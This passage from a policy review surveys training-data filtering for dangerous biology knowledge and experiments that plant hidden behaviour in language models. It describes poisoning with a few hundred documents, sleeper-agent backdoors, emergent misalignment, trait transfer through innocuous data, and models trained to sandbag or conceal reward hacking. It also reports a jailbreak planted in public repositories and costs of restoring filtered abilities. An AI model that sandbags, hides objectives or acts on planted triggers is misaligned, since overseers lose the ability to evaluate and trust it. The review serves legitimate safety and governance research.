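Neither team could compare Evo 2 with a version that had seen the missing viruses, because no such version exists. Their results show that some of the lost ability returns, but not what share. Maiwald and colleagues trained their own unfiltered models to make such a comparison.

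### Putting the knowledge in removable parts

A stricter filter lets less dangerous text through but removes more harmless science. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this problem in *Beyond Data Filtering* by collecting the unwanted knowledge in one part of the model. During training, text marked as belonging to the restricted subject changes only a reserved set of weights, which the developer then sets to zero.

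The method was tested on biology knowledge in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general ability, the model retained less biology knowledge than one trained on filtered data. The method needed about 6 per cent more computing to reach the same general performance. The model needed 92 million tokens of training to regain the lost biology knowledge, compared with 85 to 92 million for models trained on filtered data and 13 million after unlearning.

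The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling errors. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, they also absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled restricted text.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each restricted subject its own removable module. One training run can produce versions with different abilities, such as one with virology for vetted laboratories and one without it for everyone else. Training a separate filtered model for each of their five versions would have taken five times as much training. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering, and the effect grew with model size.

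The researchers score a model by the fraction of its training an ordinary model needs to reach the same performance. With labels on only half the data, the modular model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and the filtered model scored 0.85. A model with no knowledge of those subjects would score 0, so even the modular model kept a good deal of ability.

A company that keeps its weights private could use modules in place of some refusals and filters on use, because the public version would lack the knowledge. A thief who stole the full weights would still get the modules too. A company that releases its weights would have to delete the modules first, and an attacker could then try to train the ability back in, as with a filtered model.

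### What a test of a filtered model would need

If an agency tested the largest protein model from Maiwald and colleagues' study, the model would pass because it does badly on viral proteins. But anyone with the sequences filtered out of its training data, which are mostly public, could spend $79 and get a model that handles those proteins as well as the unfiltered version, which the agency might have refused to approve. Testing the model alone would miss this danger, which comes from combining the model with data that users can obtain.

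The EU's computing thresholds would not cover this case. The protein model's original training used less than a thousandth of the computing set as the threshold for systemic risk. Restoring the ability took far less than one-third of the original training compute, the amount that normally makes someone the provider of a new model.

A useful test would need at least these parts:

1. Further training on data that a plausible attacker could obtain, up to a spending limit that the testers set in advance. They should report how much ability returns at several levels of spending, because a single pass or fail hides how close the model came.

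2. Missing information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool, both alone and combined with further training. The combined attack defeated every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried.

3. Comparison models. An unfiltered model of the same design shows how much of the lost ability has returned, and a control trained on unrelated data shows whether the missing material was responsible.

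4. New problems that do not appear in the extra training data. Evo 2's perplexity fell to 2.16 on the human viruses that Black and colleagues had trained it on, but only to 3.55 on those it had not seen.

5. An examination of the model's internal states, since these may contain knowledge that does not appear in its answers.

6. A comparison with other tools. If a better one is already public, withholding the filtered model does little to reduce the risk.

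Black and colleagues want evaluations that can show with enough confidence that a danger is absent or acceptably unlikely. They also warn against relying on average scores, because a model that usually produces useless sequences could still be dangerous if it occasionally produces a working one.

Such a test needs little computing. O'Brien and colleagues ran their training attacks in about 17 hours on two chips. Collecting realistic data takes longer.

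A test that succeeds in restoring a dangerous ability also creates a dangerous model. Maiwald and colleagues did not release their models, the missing data or the code for restoring the ability, and Black and colleagues removed some details of their methods. These precautions are sensible, but they make the results harder for outsiders to check. Governments could reduce the problem by running the tests in secure facilities and publishing only which ability returned and how much it cost to restore.

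If a little fine-tuning can restore the removed knowledge, a developer can keep the weights private and control who may fine-tune the model. Filtering is still useful, because it protects against users who get past the model's refusals and makes stolen weights less valuable. The developer could give trusted users the missing knowledge through a separate database. If the weights are already public, the remaining option is to limit access to the data, as some researchers propose for data on the most dangerous pathogens.

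### Why hacking is a harder case

These experiments measured how well models answered harmless questions, predicted text or ranked mutations. None tested whether a person could do more harm with a model's help. The largest model had about 7 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when their unfiltered model got about half of the biology questions right, so they could not show how filtering would affect a model with expert knowledge.

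The evidence is weakest for hacking. Roland and colleagues measured how well a model predicted research papers about cybersecurity, but a model could do badly at this and still find a flaw in a program. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

A filter can recognise virology by its terms and sequences, but much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming, such as how a program manages memory and what happens when it receives unexpected input. A developer could remove attack code and descriptions of known flaws, but could not remove the rest without ruining the model's ability to program.

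A model pretrained on filtered text could still discover an attack by trial and error during reinforcement learning. None of these experiments included that stage, and Roland and colleagues say they do not know whether later training would strengthen or weaken the separation between their modules.

Researchers could study both problems by training four versions of one model, with and without security text and with and without reinforcement learning on attack tasks. If the versions trained without attack tasks hacked nearly as well as the others, a list of training tasks would be a poor warning of danger. The experiment would need a model large enough to hack well, so probably only the frontier companies and a few governments could run it.

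## Experiments that plant hidden behaviour through training data

Researchers can also add material to a model's training data to plant a defect, such as a backdoor or a hidden preference, and then see whether standard tests or a team of investigators can find it. Because the researchers know the defect is there, they can count how often testers miss it. They can't do this with an ordinary model, because when testers find nothing wrong, nobody knows whether there was anything to find. The main weakness of the design is that a planted defect may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident.

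### How many documents it takes

Earlier studies of poisoning during pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. On that assumption, large models look safer because they train on so much text that even a small share is more than an attacker could practically supply.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They trained 72 models, including three copies of each combination.

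The planted behaviour was harmless. The models produced gibberish when the prompt contained a certain phrase and wrote normally otherwise. One hundred documents were not enough to plant it, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens.

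Dangerous behaviour may be harder to plant than gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. A model can obey a harmful request only after it has learned to follow instructions, and the training that teaches this might weaken a backdoor planted earlier. Producing gibberish also only requires the model to break down, whereas a useful backdoor has to make a working model do something specific. In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting models from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider it unclear whether poisoned web text could give a model a lasting hidden loyalty. Outsiders who plant such text cannot control whether it survives filtering or has the intended effect.

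Two further experiments by Souly and colleagues make the result more worrying. In one, they continued pretraining an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger, which is a more specific change. In the other, they fine-tuned two chat models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Complying with harmful requests is dangerous, but to plant that behaviour an attacker would need access to a developer's fine-tuning data, which is usually private. The models rarely reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger, so a tester who almost guessed it would usually have noticed nothing.

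Banerjee and Aarne report a case outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then reportedly get past the model's safeguards. It is hard to judge from one success how often such attempts fail.

### What a 99.9 per cent filter lets through

Developers filter their training data, so an attacker has to supply more documents than the attack needs. If the attack needs *n* documents and the filter catches a share *c* of those supplied, the attacker must supply *n* / (1 − *c*). With *n* = 250 and *c* = 0.999, that is 250,000 documents.

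Banerjee and Aarne apply this calculation to a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. At their figure of 1,150 tokens per document, 250,000 documents contain about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029 per cent of the training data. Souly and colleagues give a higher average of 1,680 tokens, which raises the total to 420 million, or 0.00042 per cent. A filter that misses one poisoned document in a thousand would therefore fail if an attacker supplied about three or four of every million training tokens.

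The filter is still worth having. If an attacker plants 250 documents, there is only about a 22 per cent chance that even one gets through, so the attack fails. To succeed, the attacker would have to plant 1,000 times as many, which would stop most individuals but perhaps not a state.

The calculation extends a result from models of up to 13 billion parameters to one nearly 400 times as large, and assumes that planting a harmful behaviour takes as few documents as making a model produce gibberish. It also treats the filter's catch rate as fixed, but a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of known examples may do much worse against someone who has studied it.

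Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter never removes harmless text. At 1,150 tokens per document, 100 trillion tokens make about 87 billion documents. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of them, it would remove 87 million harmless documents along with roughly 250,000 poisoned ones. A developer could do without that much text, but an investigator checking whether anyone had attacked the model would find only one poisoned document in every 350 or so flagged documents.

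### Whether planted behaviour lasts

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested whether later training removes a planted behaviour. They trained models to be helpful in normal use and harmful when a trigger appeared. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that the trigger could be an ordinary detail, such as the current year in the model's instructions, and that the models passed standard safety evaluations.

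The behaviour survived fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey. It also survived adversarial training, in which developers try to provoke bad behaviour and then train the model against it. In some cases adversarial training made the problem worse by teaching the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they appeared safe but still had the hidden behaviour.

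Later results are more mixed. Souly and colleagues planted the language-switching backdoor, then trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, and at different speeds depending on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the data. They compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about the cause.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) easily removed hidden behaviour from models trained to underperform on tests unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the test restored the models' full performance, but training on other tasks or training the models not to refuse did not.

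All three studies may have the same explanation, which is that further training removes a planted behaviour mainly when it includes the situations in which that behaviour appears. The sandbagging models underperformed on the test questions, so training on those questions addressed the underperformance directly. Safety training without the trigger does not include the situations in which a backdoor like those in *Sleeper Agents* appears. If this is right, a developer cannot rely on general safety training to remove a defect that nobody has found.

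### Narrow training with broad effects

A dataset can also cause hidden misbehaviour without a trigger or an attacker. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, claiming for example that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

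A control experiment shows how hard it would be to predict this from the data. Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, for instance to use in teaching, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear. They suspect that the difference lies in the intention the answers seem to express. A reviewer who examined only the code would have judged the two datasets equally harmful.

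Standard tests could miss the problem too. The models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so they would have passed a test of refusals. They misbehaved more often when the questions resembled the training data, for example by asking for an answer in the form of code, so a tester who had seen that data would know which format to try. In one version of the experiment, they misbehaved only when a trigger was present.

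In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that the effect varied across test questions. They could partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers by examining how the model processed them before the narrow training. This might eventually help testers choose their questions, if they have access to the model as it was before that training.

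### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An expert who read the training data in those experiments could at least have seen that the code was insecure. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) produced a case in which the data looked entirely harmless.

Researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write thousands of number sequences. They removed any in the wrong format and trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

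Harmful traits passed on in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a model trained on insecure code as the teacher and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of well-behaved teachers. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. The researchers discarded wrong answers and anything an AI judge flagged as suspicious, which together made up 56 per cent of the teacher's output. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8 per cent of the time.

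The effect occurs only when teacher and student start from the same base model, or from two that behave very similarly. Traits passed between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share a starting point, but did not pass reliably between other pairs of different models.

A theorem helps to explain why. Suppose a teacher and a student network start with identical weights, and a small training step changes the teacher's weights by Δ_T. If the student takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, its weights change by Δ_S, where Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0. The student therefore never moves away from what the teacher learned, and except in rare cases it moves towards it. The proof covers only one very small step and does not show how large the effect will be in practice.

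Inspecting the data does not help, because the trait is not in the content. Cloud and colleagues read the most common outputs themselves, asked an AI judge to look for references to the trait, and placed the data in a model's prompt to see whether the model reacted. None of these methods reliably found the trait. A record of which model had written the data would have been more useful than inspecting it.

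Testing the student revealed the trait only because the researchers knew what to ask. An ordinary tester would find no hint of it in the numbers. Cloud and colleagues are most concerned about teachers that behave well only during evaluations, since a student that picked up this behaviour might also pass its tests.

It is uncertain how much this matters for frontier models. Developers often train new models on the outputs of earlier ones, so the shared-origin condition may often hold. But the tasks in these experiments were simple, and some animal preferences did not transfer at all in open-weight models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights. It notes that the main experiments are hard to interpret because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The theorem does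 not depend on LoRA, but the effect may be strong only when LoRA is used.

Other studies have produced poisoned data that reviewers cannot recognise. Banerjee and Aarne cite one in which an AI judge failed to pick out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another, neither the trigger nor the resulting behaviour appeared anywhere in the training data. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects either kind of poisoned data, or the transfer of traits.

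### Blind audits

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. They also trained the model to conceal this, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong in a blind audit, where investigators don't know what has been planted. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Several later studies build on this experiment.

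"Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" reports an encouraging result: teams found a concealed goal that the model did not disclose when asked. One technique was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal information it has been trained to withhold as an assistant.

But four teams are too few to establish a success rate. If each team had the same independent chance of success, three successes out of four would be compatible with a chance anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent. The teams also had an advantage that a regulator lacks, because they were looking for an unknown fault in a model that certainly had one, and there were no faultless models they could wrongly flag.

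Taylor and colleagues, mostly from AISI, added innocent models to their test. One group prepared five models: two that were sandbagging and three that were not but had odd, harmless habits, such as switching languages. A second group of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. In this phase, they could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal states, but not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly classifying all three innocent models as sandbagging.

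The investigators then had another 80 person-hours to train the models on up to 16 correct answers from each test. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training restored the sandbaggers' hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

This failure matters less for a decision about release, because a regulator can find out what a model can do without knowing whether it was sandbagging. It can train the model on a few correct answers and use the higher score. That works only where testers can supply correct answers, and Taylor and colleagues warn that their models may have been easier to restore to full performance than models that underperform without having been deliberately trained to. Their two sandbagging models also came from the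 same base model.

Probes, simple detectors that look for a pattern such as deception in a model's internal activity, gave promising but unreliable evidence. They correctly pointed to one sandbagging model, but they also flagged models that had only harmless quirks. The investigators struggled to decide how much to trust the probes.

### Repeating the audit with AI investigators

Human audits are hard to repeat, because investigators who have learned the answer cannot take part again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

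It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 per cent with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue as plain text. Tools for examining the model's internal states did less well. They raised success on the easiest models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, but made results slightly worse on the models trained most thoroughly to conceal their hidden behaviour.

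Access to a model's internals may still be useful, because the tools often produced a relevant clue that the investigator failed to use. In one case, a model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The tool highlighted the format of competition problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A human expert or a stronger AI might have understood the clue.

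How a model was trained strongly affected how often audits succeeded. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents that described the hidden behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it, and used either a weaker or a stronger method to stop them from confessing. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3 per cent for models trained on descriptions with the weaker method, and 22.2 per cent for those trained on demonstrations with the stronger one. How much a clean audit shows therefore depends on how the developer trained the model, which outsiders seldom know.

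Both figures may be too optimistic for real models. The investigator knew that each model had a planted behaviour, and faced no penalty for nine wrong guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviour from a short, narrow round of fine-tuning may be easier to find than behaviour that emerges gradually over a training run.

### Does seeing the training data help?

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. It studies services that let customers fine-tune a company's model on their own data. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, examined eight malicious fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones, 20 times each, and gave every job a risk score. Simple content filters had found nothing wrong with any of the malicious datasets.

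Egler and colleagues varied what the auditor could use. The table shows how often audits of malicious jobs raised the alarm, at two false-alarm rates.

| What the auditor could use | Detected, 1% false alarms | Detected, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
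| The training data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus harmful requests adapted to the data | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus a summary of the whole dataset | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these, plus the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Reading the training data alone helped the auditor far more than questioning the model alone, and the data helped most when the auditor could also test the model based on what it had read. Some of the datasets had taught a model to answer harmful requests written in a code. The auditor worked out the code from the examples, used it to write a harmful request, and saw that only the fine-tuned model answered. Without the data, it would have had no reason to try the code. In other cases, it found a backdoor's trigger in the data and confirmed the effect by testing the model.

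The training data helped the auditor least when its content showed no sign of the hidden behaviour. Of the eight attacks, the auditor least often detected the one that transferred traits through numbers. When it did flag this attack, it often did so because the wording of the prompts looked suspicious.

The exact percentages are fragile because each row is based on 100 audits of only five harmless datasets, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means one false alarm. That probably explains why adding a summary appears to reduce detection to 4.2 per cent at one false-alarm rate and raise it to 59.5 per cent at the other. Combining audits gave steadier results. When a second auditor reviewed ten separate audits that had used the data and questions, it detected 49.4 per cent of the malicious jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6 per cent for a single audit.

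Even the best result would be hard to use on its own. Suppose a company receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 10 are malicious. An auditor that detects 56 per cent of malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would find five or six of the malicious jobs and flag about 100 from innocent customers. Some of those false alarms would have a basis, since Egler and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can slightly weaken a model's safeguards. A company could still use their auditor to choose which jobs a person should check.

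A fine-tuning dataset is small enough for an auditor to summarise in full, and the auditor here could also compare the model with its earlier version. Neither is possible with pretraining on trillions of tokens, so investigators need some idea of what to look for, such as a strange behaviour that a test has revealed. Banerjee and Aarne consider it more tractable to search the data for the source of a known behaviour than for anything that might be harmful.

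## Rules aimed at the training data itself

An auditor who reads a model's training data finds more hidden faults than one who can only question the model, but outsiders rarely get to read the data. By the time anyone tests a finished model, its developer has already trained it on whatever the data contained. Some researchers therefore want rules on what data developers may train on, what they must report about it, and who may obtain the most dangerous material.

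### Acting before the model exists

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) makes the broadest case for such rules. Governments have mostly tried to control frontier models through computing power and capability evaluations. Limits on computing power don't determine what a model learns, and evaluations come after training and can miss abilities. If a developer removes dangerous material from the data before training, the model may never gain the ability that testers would otherwise have to find.

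Scientists, writers and website owners produce training data, other organisations collect it from the web, vendors sell it, and developers clean it and train models on it. A government can regulate any of these steps, whereas testing can't start until a model exists.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose five measures, which they justify by the properties that make data hard to control, such as how easy it is to copy. Each measure could also help with a particular failure of testing.

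1. Marker strings. A data producer puts a unique string of characters, known as a canary token, in a document with dangerous content and registers it with a regulator. The regulator privately passes the string to developers, who must leave out any document that contains it. This could keep a model from learning a dangerous subject that testers might not think to examine. People who write test questions could mark them in the same way to prevent contamination.

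2. Required filtering. Government safety agencies set the criteria, developers run automated filters before training, and auditors check that the filters work. This could remove planted documents whose trigger no tester would guess.

3. Reporting. Developers above a certain size, and the vendors who supply data, disclose their datasets to an outside auditor, with the sources, the filtering methods and any major changes. The auditor could then point testers to subjects they had overlooked.

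4. Dataset security. Developers protect their datasets, and the programs that generate synthetic data, as carefully as they protect model weights. This makes it harder for a thief to train a second, untested model on the same material.

5. Identity checks. Vendors verify who is buying large or sensitive datasets, much as banks check their customers to prevent money laundering. This could deter people from buying data to add a dangerous skill to a model that has already passed its tests.

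Marker strings are probably the easiest of these to defeat. Anyone can remove the protection by copying a document without its string, and only developers who follow the rules will search for the string. The register of strings would need strong security, because people could use a leaked list to find dangerous documents.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest introducing the measures in three phases. Regulators would start with marker strings to learn how much unauthorised use there is, then add reporting and identity checks, and require filtering and dataset security only if necessary. This order keeps the early costs low. But filtering, which would most directly stop a model from learning something dangerous, comes last, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model released in the meantime.

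The reporting rule would also apply only to expensive training runs, so it could miss small models trained on specialised data. *Data-Centric AI Governance* gives an example from image analysis, in which a specialised model with about 170 million parameters scored 81.7 out of 100 for outlining objects in pictures, while a general one with 3 billion parameters scored 73.4. Outlining objects is not dangerous in itself, but the comparison shows that a model's size can be a poor guide to its ability in a narrow field.

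The same paper proposes applying laws that already restrict some data, such as personal information, classified documents and images of child sexual abuse. This would be quicker than writing new laws for AI. But scientists can usually publish measurements of how a mutation helps a virus spread, so existing laws don't cover some of the data that worries biologists most.

### Graded limits on pathogen data

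Researchers in biology, law and security have proposed a narrower rule for that data. Their paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it. These levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar names.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use it |
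|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users whose access the provider logs and limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users with a verified identity |
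| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that are likely to infect people more transmissible, more severe, or resistant to immunity and medicines | Users with approval for a particular purpose, in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more severe or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Users who pass screening in advance, in a secure environment |

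In a secure environment of this kind, researchers send their programs to the data instead of downloading it, and staff or software check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. For the most hazardous data, the operator would also stop researchers from removing the weights of any model they trained there. Few of these environments have enough computing power to train a large AI model, so governments would have to pay for new ones.

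Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write the classification rules. A scientist would classify a project before collecting any data, and a local or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board would handle the most worrying projects itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. Unlike many earlier rules on risky biology, these would apply to private companies as well as researchers with government grants.

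Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, but this overstates its support. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues explain in their related *Science* proposal, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), that the researchers had endorsed an earlier appeal to prevent harmful uses of AI in biology. That appeal called for some control of access to data, and the framework builds on it.

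### What the tiers assume

The framework is based on the assumption that a model's abilities depend closely on the information in its training data. The filtering experiments support this for the viral sequences in the lowest restricted level. But the strictest controls apply to functional data, which records what a virus does, such as how well it binds to human cells. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* lists a shortage of such data as a current barrier to more capable models. That makes functional data a sensible target, but the filtering experiments did not measure how much a model gains from it.

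Some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will replicate. If models can generally learn what a virus does from its sequence, restricting laboratory measurements will achieve much less, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels.

The controls would apply only to newly created data, so they would not prevent the $79 attack on a filtered protein model, because most of the sequences it needs are already public. The proposal is better suited to large sets of measurements that nobody has made yet, since these take money and expertise to produce. If such data is not public, attackers have less to fine-tune an open-weight model on, and developers can release these models with less concern.

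A second way to limit misuse is to control access to the biological models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the data levels with a framework that would match checks on users to the risk of each AI tool. The framework comes from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Checks on users work only while the developer keeps the model on its own servers, whereas limits on data can still help after the weights are public.

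### What the limits would cost science

The most obvious drawback is delay. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, already screens requests for human genetic data, and its committees can take months to decide. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and they have little chance of a successful appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues cite this experience as the reason their proposal includes deadlines and appeals. Even with those measures, small laboratories would need help paying for secure computing.

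A delay could do the most harm at the start of an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response? (2026)* points out that early work on how the coronavirus enters human cells would probably have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4. Scientists shared the first genome on 10 January 2020, and vaccine designers were using such data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the limits during an outbreak, but a panel would first have had to recognise this one when nobody knew how far the virus would spread.

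One solution would be to keep data on any newly discovered human virus open until the board decides otherwise. Vaccine research would not have to wait, but dangerous findings could become public before anyone had reviewed them, and nobody could take them back. Governments would have to decide in advance whether to accept that risk or the risk of delaying vaccine research.

Other critics doubt that the benefit justifies any such burden. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts expect little effect from excluding pathogen data, because methods for designing biological molecules often rely on unrelated or widely available data. The World Health Organization regards shared pathogen genomes as crucial for detecting epidemics and tracking drug resistance. The objection to restricting these genomes applies mainly to BDL-1, the broadest restricted level, which covers data that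 many scientists use every day. A government could reduce the burden considerably by starting with the two highest levels.

Better organisation could also offset some of the burden. Judd (2026) proposes common standards for describing datasets and a single data-use agreement to replace the many incompatible ones biologists now have to sign. If the new system replaced existing paperwork, some researchers might get data faster than they do now.

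### Copyright laws and safety laws

Governments wrote most existing laws on training data to protect copyright, privacy and consumers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, and the Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The copyright part of the Commission's August 2026 requests went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. According to Mondaq, the Commission wants copyright holders to be able to see whether developers may have used their work, so that they can exercise their rights.

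California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary covers the data's sources, approximate size and processing, and whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the legislature weakened the bill. After objections about trade secrets, legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give general ranges instead of exact numbers.

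The only one of these rules written mainly for safety, President Biden's 2023 executive order, has been revoked. It required developers of certain powerful models to tell the federal government about the models' training, who held the weights, and the results of red-teaming. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), the order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but for models trained mainly on genetic sequences the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

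| Rule | Main purpose | What a safety evaluator could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| EU summary of training content | Copyright | Broad types and sources of data |
| EU data-quality rules for high-risk uses, such as health care | Accuracy and fairness | Whether the data suits the intended use, but little about dangerous skills |
| California AB 2013 | Consumer information, privacy and copyright | General categories of data and whether the developer used synthetic data |
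| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Public safety and national security | Which biological models to examine, and the results of their red-teaming (reports went only to the government) |

A list of sources written for copyright holders can incidentally help a safety evaluator, for instance if it names a database of viral genomes. But a novelist wants to know whether a particular book is in the data, while an evaluator wants to know how much virology or attack code remains after filtering, even if none of the documents are copyrighted.

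It was sensible to use data in a rule about models by setting the lower American threshold, since a biological model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. But the threshold was probably still too high. The largest protein model in the filtering experiments took about 5.7 × 10^21 calculations to train, roughly one-eighteenth of that threshold. A rule based on the kind of data, whatever the amount of computing, would cover such models, but it would also cover many harmless academic projects unless it applied only to a narrow class of data.

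### Will disclosure change anything?

Shen and colleagues doubt that current disclosure laws will achieve even their own aims. First, the required information is often too general. People who want to know whether a model trained on their data, and evaluators who want to check for contamination, need a way to ask about specific documents. None of the disclosure policies Shen and colleagues examined requires developers to answer such questions.

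Enforcement is also weak in California. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and penalties under the state's general unfair competition law reach $2,500 per violation, far less than the fines the EU can impose. By January 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had posted statements under the law. Anthropic gave the most detail, while OpenAI and Google gave short, general descriptions. xAI had instead sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech.

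Regulators would struggle to check a disclosure about training data even if they could punish a false one. A model may never reproduce a document it learned from, so its outputs cannot prove that the document was left out of the training data. Even a word-for-word match isn't reliable proof that the document was included, because language models can sometimes complete a passage they never trained on. Regulators therefore need access to the data or to trustworthy records of the training process.

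Shen and colleagues compare regulating training data with regulating food labels in the United States. In a 1994 sample, the federal food regulator found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008, it won only two court orders against misleading labels. Measuring a vitamin is much simpler than checking trillions of words of training data, and AI regulators have far fewer specialists than the food regulator.

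Some of this criticism matters less when the goal is safety. Consumers may not understand a long description of a dataset or have a better product to switch to, but a government evaluator can understand it and respond by running another test. Confidential reports would also give developers less reason to be vague, since a detailed public statement can help copyright holders sue them. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers tell only the government how they collect and filter data for current and planned training runs. But these reports would still be hard to verify, and journalists and competitors who might notice a false statement would not see them.

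### Copying, synthetic data and sheer volume

The simplest objection to governing data is that it is easy to copy, so one leak can permanently defeat a restriction. This is a strong argument against trying to withdraw material that is already online, but a weaker one against restricting data that doesn't exist yet, which a government can protect before the first copy spreads. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the biological proposal, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but that providers should know who downloads the data.

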